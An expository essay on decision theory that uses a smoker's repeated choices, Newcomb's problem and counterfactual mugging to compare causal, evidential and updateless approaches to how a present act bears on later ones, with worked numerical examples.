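# Acting now for the sake of one's later choices: correlation, self-prediction and rationality over time

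## The question and the basic concepts

Many choices recur. A smoker who wants to quit has to decide about one cigarette today, and she knows she will face much the same decision on most days for years. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, and psychologists who work on self-control both ask whether the later choices give her a reason to choose well today.

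Taken alone, today's cigarette is hard to argue against, because it gives some pleasure and adds only a tiny harm to a lifetime of smoking. Baumeister (2017) reports the psychiatrist George Ainslie's remark that it is almost always rational to have one more. But a smoker who uses this argument every day never stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls this a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice in a series looks well suited to the agent's concerns but the series as a whole serves them badly. The philosopher Warren Quinn invented an extreme case. A man wears a device with 1,001 settings that passes electric current through his body. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He cannot feel the difference between adjacent settings, so every step looks worth taking, yet the steps eventually lead to excruciating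 pain.

Now suppose that the smoker abstains today. She is probably more likely to abstain tomorrow than if she had smoked, if only because the same character and determination lie behind both choices. Her *later self* is the smoker at a later choice point, deciding with the beliefs and preferences she has then. The question is whether she can have a reason to abstain today because of what abstaining indicates about her later self, even if it does nothing to make her later self abstain.

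### How one act can bear on another

Abstaining today might cause her to abstain tomorrow, by weakening a habit or leaving her with an encouraging memory. If she abstains by throwing the pack away or by betting a friend $500 that she will last the month, she changes the situation in which she will later choose. Nobody disputes that such effects count as reasons.

The smoker's abstaining today might also be evidence that she will abstain tomorrow without causing her to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, the next is more likely to land heads too, because both depend on the bias, but the first toss does not influence the second. Similarly, the smoker's choices today and tomorrow would both depend on her disposition.

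There may also be no link between today's choice and later ones. A smoker who abstains today because every shop is shut learns little about whether they will abstain tomorrow, when the shops will be open. Similarly, a run of heads from a coin known to be fair gives no information about the next toss.

In real life the causal and evidential links occur together. They can be separated in a thought experiment where the smoker will wake tomorrow with no memory of today, and her body and surroundings will be the same whether or not she abstains today. Abstaining today then can't causally help her abstain tomorrow, but it is still evidence of what she will do, because an onlooker who saw her abstain could use it to forecast her choice.

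An act can even be evidence of something that it makes less likely. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, gives the example of buying a Rolex. Someone who doesn't know how much money she has and learns that she owns a Rolex has good evidence that she is rich, since mostly rich people buy them, but buying one would make her poorer.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

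Two theories of rational choice differ over which of these links matter. Under both, an agent should maximise expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, but the theories differ over which probabilities to use.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) judges an act by how good the world can be expected to be, given that the agent does it. For an act A and possible states of the world S, the formula is

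EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

The formula multiplies the probability of each state, conditional on the act, by the utility of doing the act in that state, and adds up the results. P(S | A) is an ordinary conditional probability, the one an agent would adopt for S on learning that she had done A.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) judges an act by what it can be expected to bring about. One standard version replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional:

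EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A & S)

Here A > S means "if the agent were to do A, S would obtain". When the agent is sure that her act has no influence on S, P(A > S) equals P(S), whichever act she considers. Causal decision theorists also write the formula in other ways, some of which build the causal facts into the states instead, but the versions agree in ordinary cases.

Some invented figures illustrate this for the smoker. Let today's cigarette be worth 5 to her on balance, and let staying off cigarettes for the rest of the month be worth 100. She thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of staying off if she abstains today and a 40 per cent chance if she smokes, and she is sure that the difference is purely evidential. Under EDT, abstaining scores 0.6 × 100 = 60 and smoking scores 5 + 0.4 × 100 = 45, so she abstains. Under CDT, she uses the same probability of staying off, q, for both acts. Abstaining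 scores 100q and smoking scores 100q + 5, so she smokes.

The best-known case in which the two theories differ is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. It involves a *predictor*, a being or device that reliably forecasts people's choices and rewards or penalises them according to its forecasts. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. If the predictor forecast that she would take only the opaque box, it has put $1,000,000 inside. If it forecast that she would take both, it has left the opaque box empty. She knows all this, and the predictor has already acted when she chooses.

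| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers an agent who is 95 per cent confident in the forecast and cares only about money. Her evidential expected utility for one box is 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000. For both boxes it is 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. So EDT favours one box, and with these sums it would do so for any predictor more than 50.05 per cent accurate. Under CDT the accuracy makes no difference, because nothing the agent does now can change whether the money is in the opaque box. Whatever probability she gives to its being there, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

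People who favour one box point out that those who take one box nearly always leave with a million and those who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Their opponents answer that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but flying business class wouldn't make anyone rich. They also ask the agent to imagine a friend who wants her to do well and has seen inside the opaque box. The friend would advise taking both boxes, whatever she saw. Philosophers have argued over this for more than fifty years without settling it. Some causal decision theorists concede that a person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition will cause a favourable forecast. They still hold that once the boxes are on the table, the rational act is to take both.

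A case of this kind doesn't need a predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two prisoners, isolated from each other, who are psychological twins. Each does better by acting uncooperatively whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If one cooperates, that is strong evidence that the other does too, though neither can affect what the other does. The smoker's later self resembles such a twin, except that the smoker will make tomorrow's choice herself. It isn't obvious that this helps her now. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, an essay written from the causal side, an agent controls only what she does at the present choice point, and what would happen if she chose differently at other times is irrelevant to what she should do.

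### Later conditionals, policies and what to do with information

A *later conditional* is a statement of what the later self would do if a given situation arose, such as "if someone offers me a cigarette at Saturday's party, I will refuse". It can be true or false even if no one makes the offer.

A *policy*, or plan, specifies what the agent does in every situation it might meet, so it settles all the conditionals about what the agent would do later. "Refuse every cigarette, except on New Year's Eve" is a policy for the smoker's choices about cigarettes.

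EDT can be extended to a series of choices in more than one way. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) distinguishes an agent who treats only her next action as evidence from one who treats her whole future policy as evidence. The two versions coincide for a single decision but differ for the smoker. In the action version, she asks how the month is likely to go given that she abstains today, so she must also forecast whether she will abstain on later days. In the policy version, she asks how the month is likely to go given that she abstains every day, so she no longer has to forecast her own conduct. Her original question fits the action version, since today's cigarette is the only one she can refuse today.

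Agents also differ in how they use information. An *updateful* agent chooses the best act given everything it has learned and gives no weight to possibilities it has ruled out. An *updateless* agent chooses the act that belongs to the best policy as judged from an earlier standpoint, even after it has learned which possibility is actual. In an example from the discussion site LessWrong, Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her, and Bob then steals something small. If Alice is updateful, she lets it go, because the theft has already happened and carrying out the threat would only leave her worse off. If she is updateless, she carries it out, because a policy of retaliating, judged in advance, would have deterred most thieves and so would rarely have left her worse off.

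CDT and EDT in their usual forms are both updateful. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory as an alternative, but the arguments for it are separate from the smoker's question. She knows her current situation and is asking whether her later choices give her a reason now, not which policy would have looked best before she started smoking.

### Three ways through a decision tree

Each cigarette has only a small effect, but the smoker often struggles partly because her preferences shift as the cigarette gets closer. Bermúdez illustrates such a shift with money in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*. Someone may prefer $10 today to $11 tomorrow, but prefer $11 in 101 days to $10 in 100 days. As the hundred days run out, that person comes to prefer the $10. Writers on temptation call the $10 the *smaller-sooner* reward and the $11 the *larger-later* reward.

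Bermúdez draws the situation as a tree with two choice points, and the smoker's case fits it. In the evening she can give her pack to a neighbour, which guarantees a smoke-free morning but embarrasses her somewhat, or she can keep it and choose again in the morning between smoking and abstaining. Suppose that in the evening she values a smoke-free morning at 10, the same morning with the embarrassment at 8, and the cigarette at 3. She also knows that by morning, with the pack in reach, she will prefer the cigarette.

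A *myopic* chooser, sometimes called naive, takes whichever branch looks best at the time without asking whether her later self will follow the plan. The best path on the evening's figures is to keep the pack and then abstain, so she keeps the pack. In the morning smoking looks best, so she smokes, and she ends with an outcome worth 3 on the evening's figures.

A *sophisticated* chooser reasons backwards. She first works out that she will smoke in the morning if she still has the pack, so she rules out "keep it and abstain" as a possible outcome. The remaining options are giving the pack away, worth 8, and keeping it and smoking, worth 3, so she gives it away.

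A *resolute* chooser keeps the pack and abstains in the morning because that was the plan, although at that moment she would rather smoke. She gets the full 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* says it is unclear what it would mean to choose against one's own preferences, all things considered, to keep to an earlier plan, and any defence of resolute choice has to answer this doubt.

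### Expectations that depend on themselves

Backward reasoning works well when the forecast of what the later self will choose is a fixed input. The standard illustration is Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and still get home. He foresees that if he sails past them unrestrained he will stay on their island, so he has himself tied to the mast. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his decision, the probability that the later Ulysses will choose the sirens is 1 and the probability that he will choose home is 0, and Ulysses takes these probabilities as given when he decides what to do.

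The smoker is not given such numbers. How likely she thinks she is to abstain tomorrow depends partly on whether she abstains today. If she takes that evidence into account, whether she abstains today also depends on how likely she thinks she is to abstain tomorrow. Either a pessimistic or an optimistic expectation can therefore sustain itself. Take the earlier figures of 5 for today's cigarette and 100 for the rest of the month. If she is certain that she will relapse whatever she does today, abstaining scores 0 and smoking scores 5, so she smokes, and the lapse confirms her low opinion of herself. If she thinks that abstaining today would put her on course for the month, she abstains, which gives her grounds for thinking the same tomorrow.

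Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, calls this process recursive self-prediction and argues that much of what people call willpower consists of it. On his account, the smoker treats each choice as a test case for what her future selves will choose. He also describes a dieter at a lunch buffet who tries to judge whether the food on her plate looks like a lapse, rather than simply how hungry she is. She knows that the prospect of a lapse may itself make her hungrier, so her estimate changes while she is making it. Unrelated conduct can also affect such predictions. A recovering alcoholic who catches herself putting off a chore may conclude that her will is weaker than she thought and become less confident that she will stay sober. The review *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes the same loop, in which expected outcomes and preferences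 shape each other, and gives it as a reason the process is hard to study directly.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can predict her own choice while she is making it. Isaac Levi held that she cannot, because deliberation crowds out prediction. If he is right, EDT faces a basic problem, since it uses the conditional probability P(S | A), which is P(S & A) divided by P(A), and P(A) is the probability of the agent's own act. James Joyce thought that a deliberating agent may assign such probabilities, and that if she regards herself as free, she need not match them to the evidence she had beforehand about what she would do. The smoker is not deciding today about tomorrow's cigarette, so she can predict whether she will smoke it as she might predict a friend's behaviour. But tomorrow she will be deliberating, and on Joyce's view she will then be entitled to set today's prediction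 aside.

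## How much a present act reveals about later acts

A smoker deciding today has to predict her later choices, even if she may set that prediction aside tomorrow. Under EDT, she should take into account whatever today's choice reveals about the later ones. How much this affects her decision depends on what she gives up by abstaining now, how much she values the later abstentions, and how far today's act shifts their probabilities.

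### Adding up the later occasions

Suppose that the smoker will face ten more cigarettes after today's, one a day. Smoking today is worth 1 more to her than abstaining. The later cigarettes tempt her less from a distance, and as of today she would rather abstain from each of them. She values each later abstention at 0.8, after subtracting the pleasure she will miss.

Let G stand for abstaining today, B for smoking today, and Gᵢ for abstaining on later occasion i. Let c be the cost of abstaining today and vᵢ the value of abstaining on occasion i. If these values simply add up, the two acts score as follows under EDT:

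EU(G) = −c + Σ vᵢ × P(Gᵢ | G)

EU(B) = Σ vᵢ × P(Gᵢ | B)

Subtracting one from the other gives the evidential value of a good act now:

EU(G) − EU(B) = −c + Σ vᵢ × [P(Gᵢ | G) − P(Gᵢ | B)]

The difference in square brackets is the *evidential gap*, which measures how much more probable a later act is given one present act than given the alternative. If the smoker is 60 per cent likely to abstain on a later day given that she abstains today, and 40 per cent likely given that she smokes, the gap is 0.2. With the same gap on all ten days, the later terms add up to 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6. That is more than the 1 she gives up by abstaining today, so EDT recommends abstaining, for a net gain of 0.6. The same calculation applies to the earlier example, in which a smoke-free month was worth 100 and today's cigarette 5. There is only one later term, so the result is −5 + 100 × 0.2 = 15, which is the difference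 between the scores of 60 and 45.

The sum depends on the gap between her chance of abstaining later if she abstains today and her chance if she smokes today, not on how optimistic she is. A smoker who is 95 per cent sure of abstaining on every later day, whatever she does today, gains nothing on the later days by abstaining now. A smoker who gives herself a 25 per cent chance after abstaining and a 5 per cent chance after smoking gains as much as one who puts those chances at 60 and 40 per cent, because the gap is 20 points in both cases.

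A small gap can be enough to favor abstaining when there are many later occasions. With ten later occasions worth 0.8 each, abstaining is the better choice for any gap above 0.125. With a gap of 0.2, she needs at least seven such occasions. The gap can vary from one occasion to another. Abstaining alone at home may reveal a lot about other evenings at home and little about parties, so the formula uses a different gap for each.

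The later choices don't have to be independent of one another, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when they are correlated. But the total value does have to be the sum of the values of the individual choices. If a single lapse would undo all the good of abstaining, she has to consider how much today's act raises the probability of ten abstentions in a row.

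### The same sum under causal decision theory

Under CDT, the later terms become vᵢ × P(G > Gᵢ) if she abstains and vᵢ × P(B > Gᵢ) if she smokes. Without a causal link, both probabilities equal her overall probability of abstaining on that day, q, which is assumed to be the same for all ten days. Abstaining today then scores −1 + 8q and smoking scores 8q, so smoking scores 1 more for every value of q.

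The terms for later days return to the causal sum when today's act affects later acts. If abstaining today would weaken her habit and so raise her chance of abstaining on each later day by 0.2, the causal sum is also −1 + 1.6, and she should abstain according to CDT.

Most real cases are mixed. If the gap is 0.2 but only 0.05 of it comes from the weakened habit, the later benefit of abstaining today is 10 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.4 under CDT and still 1.6 under EDT. The CDT figure is less than what she gives up by abstaining, so she smokes if she follows CDT. As with the Rolex, the causal part can also be negative, for instance if abstaining today would leave her with a stronger craving tomorrow.

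Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, draw the same distinction in a mathematical theory of artificial agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. Such an agent considers many hypotheses, each describing how the agent behaves and how the world responds. Within any one hypothesis, an act can influence what happens next. The act can also change how strongly the agent believes each hypothesis, because some made the act more likely than others did. A conditional probability combines both effects, while CDT counts only the act's influence on what happens next. Whether the purely evidential part of the gain is a reason to act is a separate dispute.

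### Where the gap comes from

A simple model shows how an act that influences nothing later can still produce a large gap. Suppose that there are two types of people. On each occasion, *accepters* make the present sacrifice that a good act requires with probability 0.9, and *refusers* make it with probability 0.1. The smoker makes the sacrifice when she abstains. She doesn't know her type and gives each a probability of 0.5.

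If she pays now, Bayes' rule gives the probability that she is a payer:

P(payer | pays now) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

She can then forecast a later choice by averaging over the two types:

P(pays later | pays now) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If she refuses now, the probability that she is a payer falls to 0.1, and the forecast changes with it:

P(pays later | refuses now) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

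The probability of later payment is 0.82 if the smoker pays now and 0.18 if she refuses, a gap of 0.64. With ten later occasions worth 0.8 each, their expected value is 5.12 higher if she pays now, at a cost of 1. But in this model the present act doesn't affect later ones. A payer who refuses today is still 90 per cent likely to pay tomorrow. Under CDT, the smoker keeps the probability of each type at 0.5 while she compares her options, so she forecasts later payment at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whichever act she considers.

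The gap of 0.64 is the product of two differences, each of 0.8. The probability that she is a payer is 0.9 if she pays and 0.1 if she refuses, and the probability of paying on a later occasion is 0.8 higher for payers than for refusers. Both differences would shrink if the types were less distinct. If payers paid with probability 0.6 and refusers with probability 0.4, each difference would be 0.2 and the gap only 0.04, so ten later occasions would add 0.32 and paying wouldn't be worth it. The gap of 0.2 in the first example corresponds to probabilities of about 0.72 and 0.28. All these figures assume even odds on the two types. An agent who already knew her type would learn nothing about it from her act.

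People don't really come in two types, so the smoker might instead treat her rate of paying as an unknown number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, like the bias of an unfamiliar coin. The probability of a later payment would then be 2/3 after one payment and 1/3 after one refusal, a gap of 1/3. Ten later occasions would add about 2.7, still well above the cost.

The two-type model also assumes that her type never changes, so today's act reveals as much about the tenth day as about tomorrow. Suppose instead that her type has a 20 per cent chance of being redrawn each night, with both types equally likely. The gap then shrinks by a fifth each day. If it starts at 0.64, the ten later days add about 1.8, so paying is still worthwhile. If it starts at 0.2, they add only about 0.6, and she does better to refuse.

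If only ten payments in a row would have any value, the gain from paying now depends on the chance of completing all ten. A payer has about a 35 per cent chance of doing so, and a refuser has practically none. The full run is about 31 per cent likely after a payment now and about 3.5 per cent likely after a refusal. If the run were worth 8 in total, the gain would be about 2.2 instead of 5.12.

### Conditioning on the next act or on the whole policy

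The smoker's type is a hidden fact that influences what she does. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, the computer scientists Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter build hidden facts of this kind into a general model of repeated choice. At each step the agent acts and then observes something, which has a utility. A hidden state, such as the agent's type or an illness, may influence both the acts and the observations. The agent has a probability distribution P over hidden states, observations and acts, including its own future acts. P must give every available act a positive probability, because the agent can't condition on an act that has probability zero.

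Let h be the history so far, a the next act, e the observation that follows, and u(e) its utility. *Sequential action-evidential decision theory* values an act like this:

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

V(h, a, e) is the value of following a given policy from that point until a fixed final step. The agent repeats the calculation at each later step and conditions on each act only when it reaches that act.

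*Sequential policy-evidential decision theory* uses the same formula but replaces P(e | h, a) with P(e | h, a, π), where π is the rest of the policy. The agent therefore treats everything it plans to do later as evidence about what it will observe next.

The causal version uses P(e | h, do(a)). The "do" means the agent imagines setting the act from outside, so the act carries no information about the hidden state. Setting a whole policy this way instead of a single act makes no difference for CDT, since neither provides any evidence.

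The action version and the causal version differ only in that the action version conditions the probability of the hidden state on the act under consideration as well as the history, while the causal version conditions it on the history alone. In the two-type model, a smoker who is considering abstaining therefore gives "payer" a probability of 0.9 under the action version and 0.5 under the causal version. Once she has abstained, that act is part of the history, so under the causal version she also raises the probability to 0.9 and forecasts abstention tomorrow at 0.82.

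EDT and CDT also require different information. If reliable statistics on people like her put the gap at 0.64, EDT requires no other information about it. CDT also requires information about whether the gap reflects a hidden type or an effect of the first abstention, so its verdict can change when the modeller moves uncertainty into or out of the hidden state. Everitt, Leike and Hutter consider it an open question where to put that uncertainty.

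### A worked example: the doctor and the kitten

One of their examples distinguishes the two evidential versions. A man has a 50% chance of carrying a parasite that makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill, which is a loss of 10. He first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges a fee worth 4 and removes the parasite if he has it. Infected and healthy people are equally likely to stay away from the doctor, so staying away is no evidence about his health.

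If he stays away, he will certainly meet a kitten if he is healthy, but if he is infected he will meet one with probability 0.2 and otherwise fall ill. Petting the kitten is worth 1. An infected person who meets it pets it with probability 0.8, and a healthy person with probability 0.2. Petting has no effect on whether he is infected.

The calculation starts with the last choice. Suppose he has stayed away and met the kitten. Given the meeting and his next act, the probability that he is infected is 1/21 if he leaves the kitten alone and 4/9 if he pets it. Leaving it alone is worth (1/21) × (−10), or about −0.5. Petting it is worth (4/9) × (−10) + 1, or about −3.4. Both evidential versions therefore leave the kitten alone.

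When the man decides whether to see the doctor under the action version, he conditions only on staying away. His probability of falling ill without meeting a kitten is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and his probability of meeting one is 0.6. Staying away is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.48), or about −4.3. Seeing the doctor is worth −4, so he goes.

Under the policy version, he also conditions on leaving the kitten alone if he meets one. Healthy people are more likely to do that, so he treats the policy as evidence that he is healthy, even though he hasn't yet made that choice and may never face it. The probability of falling ill without meeting a kitten drops from 0.4 to 10/31, or about 0.32, and the probability of meeting one rises to 21/31. Staying away from the doctor is now worth about −3.5, so he doesn't go.

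A causal decision theorist would pet the kitten, because petting can't give him the parasite. On the same figures, staying away would be worth about −4.4 to him, so he would also see the doctor.

| Version | What he counts as evidence when deciding about the doctor | Value of staying away | Value of the doctor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | Staying away | −4.3 | −4 | Doctor |
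| Policy-evidential | Staying away and leaving any kitten alone | −3.5 | −4 | No doctor |
| Causal | Neither | −4.4 | −4 | Doctor |

The policy version's result depends on a choice that has no effect. The model has everyone act twice, so a man who has already fallen ill still makes a second choice, and the model gives each option there a probability of one half. A policy must name one of these options, so conditioning on the policy halves the weight of the branch in which he falls ill without meeting a kitten. Without this idle choice, the same formula would value staying away at about −5.1, and the policy version would favour going to the doctor too. Infected people seldom meet a kitten, so they would seldom have the chance to depart from the policy, and following it would no longer be good news.

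If he instead conditioned on being the sort of person who would leave a kitten alone, his probability of infection would fall to 0.2, and staying away would be worth −2. Conditioning on acts that fit a policy therefore differs from conditioning on the disposition behind it, and the verbal argument for skipping the doctor relies on conditioning on the disposition.

### An agent that can choose only its present act

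The action version suits the smoker's question better, since today's cigarette is the only one she can refuse today. The policy version would give her a much stronger case for abstaining. If she compares "abstain every day" with "smoke every day", the first option includes the later abstentions, so each gap becomes 1 and the later days are worth the full 8, compared with 1.6 on the original gap of 0.2. If abstaining means giving up a benefit of 5 today, she would favour it if she could choose the whole policy, but not if she can choose only today's act.

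Everitt, Leike and Hutter let an agent adopt a policy that scores well in advance only if, at every later point, it also recommends the act that is best by the theory's own standard. Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing and the predictor is 99 per cent accurate. Under the policy version of the theory, "look, then take only the opaque box" is worth $990,000, because following the plan is evidence that the money is there. Under the action version it is worth $500,000, because the decision to look is not evidence about what the box contains. But an agent who looked and saw the million would then prefer to take both boxes, for $1,001,000. Even the policy version therefore rejects the plan, and the agent takes only the opaque box, without looking inside.

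The action version doesn't perfectly fit the smoker either. To value today's act, it assumes that she will do whatever the theory recommends at each later point. It therefore derives her later acts by backward reasoning, whereas the value formula treats them as uncertain and uses today's act to forecast them. If backward reasoning showed that she would smoke on every later day whatever she did now, no gap would remain.

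Meulemans and colleagues define an agent that is closer to her situation, which they call a one-step planner. It chooses only its present act and predicts its later acts from a model of itself:

Q(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) × [(1 − γ) × r(e) + γ × V(h, a, e)]

Here r(e) is the immediate reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. V(h, a, e) is the reward the agent expects from then on if it behaves as its self-model predicts. The agent updates the self-model on both the act it is considering and what it observes.

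The two-type model fits this scheme, with "I am a payer" and "I am a refuser" as the two hypotheses. When the agent considers paying, its probability of being a payer rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and it gives later payments a probability of 0.82. When it considers refusing, it gives them a probability of 0.18. Apart from the discounting by γ, this is the comparison in the value formula. One difference is that the planner keeps the same reward function throughout its life, while the smoker values tomorrow's cigarette differently today than she will tomorrow, so her sum has to use the values she has today.

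Meulemans and colleagues build their theory on the action version. They set the policy version aside because it is hard to formalise in their framework and has little in common with current AI prediction models. These practical reasons don't show that the policy version is mistaken.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study an idealised agent that predicts its own actions and observations together and follows a rule like the action version. They call the rule arguably somewhat short-sighted, because the agent plans ahead but doesn't condition on the later decisions it intends to make.

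The objection has some force, since an intention can be good evidence of what a person will do. But the smoker can take her intention into account without treating the later abstentions as settled. She can count it among the facts she already knows and ask what today's act adds. Suppose she intends to abstain on all ten later days, and this intention raises her probability of abstaining on each of them from 0.6 to 0.8 if she abstains today, and from 0.4 to 0.6 if she smokes. Whichever she does, she can expect two more smoke-free days than she could without the intention. But the gap between the two probabilities is still 0.2, so abstaining today still gains her 1.6 and loses her 1.

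## Paying now in repeated games against a predictor

A game against a predictor can separate causes from evidence more cleanly than the smoker's case does, because the game's designer decides what the predictor knows and when. Such a game can also reward an agent for what she would do in a situation that never arises. For example, she can gain money because she would later pay if the predictor asked, even if it never asks.

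### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on LessWrong. An honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it falls heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it falls tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it forecast that she would pay on heads. (Nesov had heads and tails the other way round.)

| What she would do on heads | Heads | Tails | Average |
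|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, anyone who cares about money would want to be someone who pays. But the player first hears of the game after the coin has landed heads, when the predictor asks for her $100. Nesov adds that her answer will affect nothing else and that she will never meet the predictor again.

An updateful agent refuses to pay. She knows that the coin landed heads, so she gives tails no weight. Under CDT, she refuses because paying only loses her $100. She also refuses under EDT, although EDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Paying would be good evidence that the predictor had forecast payment, but that forecast earns her money only on tails. Under both theories, the value of paying is −100 and the value of refusing is 0.

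Updateful agents, whether they follow CDT or EDT, also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if they can see into the opaque box before choosing. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time nearly always foresees this, so these agents nearly always find the box empty and leave with $1,000. An agent whose policy is to take only the opaque box, whatever she sees in it, nearly always leaves with $1,000,000.

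### Repeating the game with fresh coins

Now suppose that the predictor will come back and toss a fresh coin each time. Let N be the number of later rounds. The evidential gap, g, now concerns whether she would pay if asked in a later round. Being disposed to pay is worth $4,950 on average in each later round, so under EDT

EU(pay) − EU(refuse) = −100 + N × g × 4,950

She should pay when N × g × 4,950 is more than 100.

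Suppose the gap is only 0.01, as it is for an agent who thinks she is 51 per cent likely to pay in a later round if she pays now and 50 per cent likely if she refuses. Each later round then contributes $49.50. Two later rounds contribute $99, which is a dollar too little to make her pay now, but three contribute $148.50, so she pays. In the two-type model, where the gap is 0.64, a single later round contributes $3,168.

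She doesn't have to know how many rounds remain. If there is always a chance p that another round will follow, the expected number of later rounds is p / (1 − p). With a gap of 0.01, she should pay if p is above about 67 per cent.

The $4,950 assumes a predictor that never errs. If the predictor is right about both payers and refusers with probability a, being disposed to pay is worth $5,000 × (2a − 1) − $50 per round. At 90 per cent accuracy that is $3,950, and three later rounds are still enough with a gap of 0.01. The value per round falls to zero at 50.5 per cent accuracy.

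The agent could also meet a different sort of predictor in later rounds. A commenter under Nesov's post imagined one that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay in the original game. If a share s of her later encounters are with this opposite predictor, being disposed to pay is worth (1 − s) × 4,950 − s × 10,000 per encounter, which is positive only if s is below about a third. Another commenter replied that once the original predictor has appeared, she has no comparable reason to believe in its opposite. That is a fair answer about the present round, but an agent who pays for the sake of later rounds needs some view about which predictors she will meet in them.

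### Later conditionals and the lost prize

The formula doesn't include the prize she would have won on tails in the present round. If the predictor had offered a million on tails this time, or nothing at all, the case for paying now would be just as strong, provided the gap stayed the same. She pays because paying is evidence that she would also pay in later rounds. In about half of those rounds the coin will land tails, and she will collect the prize instead of being asked to pay.

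A variant in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an essay on updateless decision theory (UDT), separates the two motives. The predictor returns every week forever but always uses the result of the original toss. An updateful agent who knows that this toss fell heads expects only further requests for $100. Evidence that she will pay in later rounds is now bad news, and the formula becomes −100 − N × g × 100. With a gap of 0.01, each later round makes paying now a dollar worse. An updateless agent keeps paying because, judged from before the toss, paying every time is the same good bargain on a larger scale, though the essay remarks that she may feel foolish by the hundredth week. So repetition gives an updateful agent a reason to pay only if later rounds depend on tosses whose results she doesn't yet know.

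The same structure occurs in a card game from *Embedded Agency* (2019). Alice draws a card, which is high or low with equal probability, and she may show it. Her opponent, who is an excellent judge of how she plays, then states his probability that the card is high. She loses the square of that probability in dollars. When she holds a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she shows every low card, her opponent can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card. She then loses an average of 50 cents a deal, compared with 25 cents if she never shows a card.

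In a series of deals, hiding a low card now costs her 25 cents, assuming her opponent knows she always hides. Being disposed to hide saves her an average of 25 cents in each later deal. Because these amounts are equal, hiding now is worthwhile only if N × g exceeds 1, where N is the number of later deals and g is the gap. With a gap of 0.2, she needs at least six later deals. In counterfactual mugging with the same gap, one later round would be enough because the prize is so large compared with the payment.

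### Three kinds of predictor

Whether CDT also tells the agent to pay depends on how the predictor makes its forecasts.

Suppose the predictor learns from her record and, in a simple version, forecasts that she will do whatever she did the last time it asked. Paying now then causes a favourable forecast, which lasts until the predictor asks again. If one round remains, paying $100 gives her a 50 per cent chance of $10,000, which is worth $5,000 in expectation. In a longer game the expected benefit approaches $10,000, because the forecast holds through every tails round before the next heads. So according to CDT, she should pay, even if she doesn't expect to pay again, since this predictor looks only at what she has already done.

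*Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (online 2022) draws a similar distinction in Newcomb's problem, using results from game theory to conclude that one should take both boxes in a single game and one box if the game repeats indefinitely. It builds on David Lewis's demonstration that the problem can be modelled as a prisoner's dilemma in which taking one box counts as cooperating. Cooperation can be worthwhile in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because the other player can respond later to what one does now. The argument therefore applies to a predictor that reacts to the agent's record, but it does not support taking one box against a predictor that made all its forecasts before the game began.

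Now suppose that the predictor examined the agent before the first round and sealed a forecast for every round. Her payment can't change the forecasts, but it is still evidence of what they are. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that her acts and the forecasts are correlated because both depend on how she makes decisions. The predictor doesn't have to make decisions the same way.

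EDT recommends that she pay if there are enough later rounds, while CDT recommends that she refuse every time. If paying would also strengthen a habit of paying, the habit is a further cost under CDT, because it would lose her an average of $50 in each later round without improving the sealed forecasts.

An agent who always refuses to pay wins nothing from this predictor, while one who always pays averages $4,950 a round. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* attributes the difference to how a causal agent compares her options, which is by imagining that her acts vary while the forecasts stay fixed. She does this even if the predictor had direct access to the process that produces her acts. An agent who follows functional decision theory, the alternative the paper examines, assumes that this process determines both the act and the forecast.

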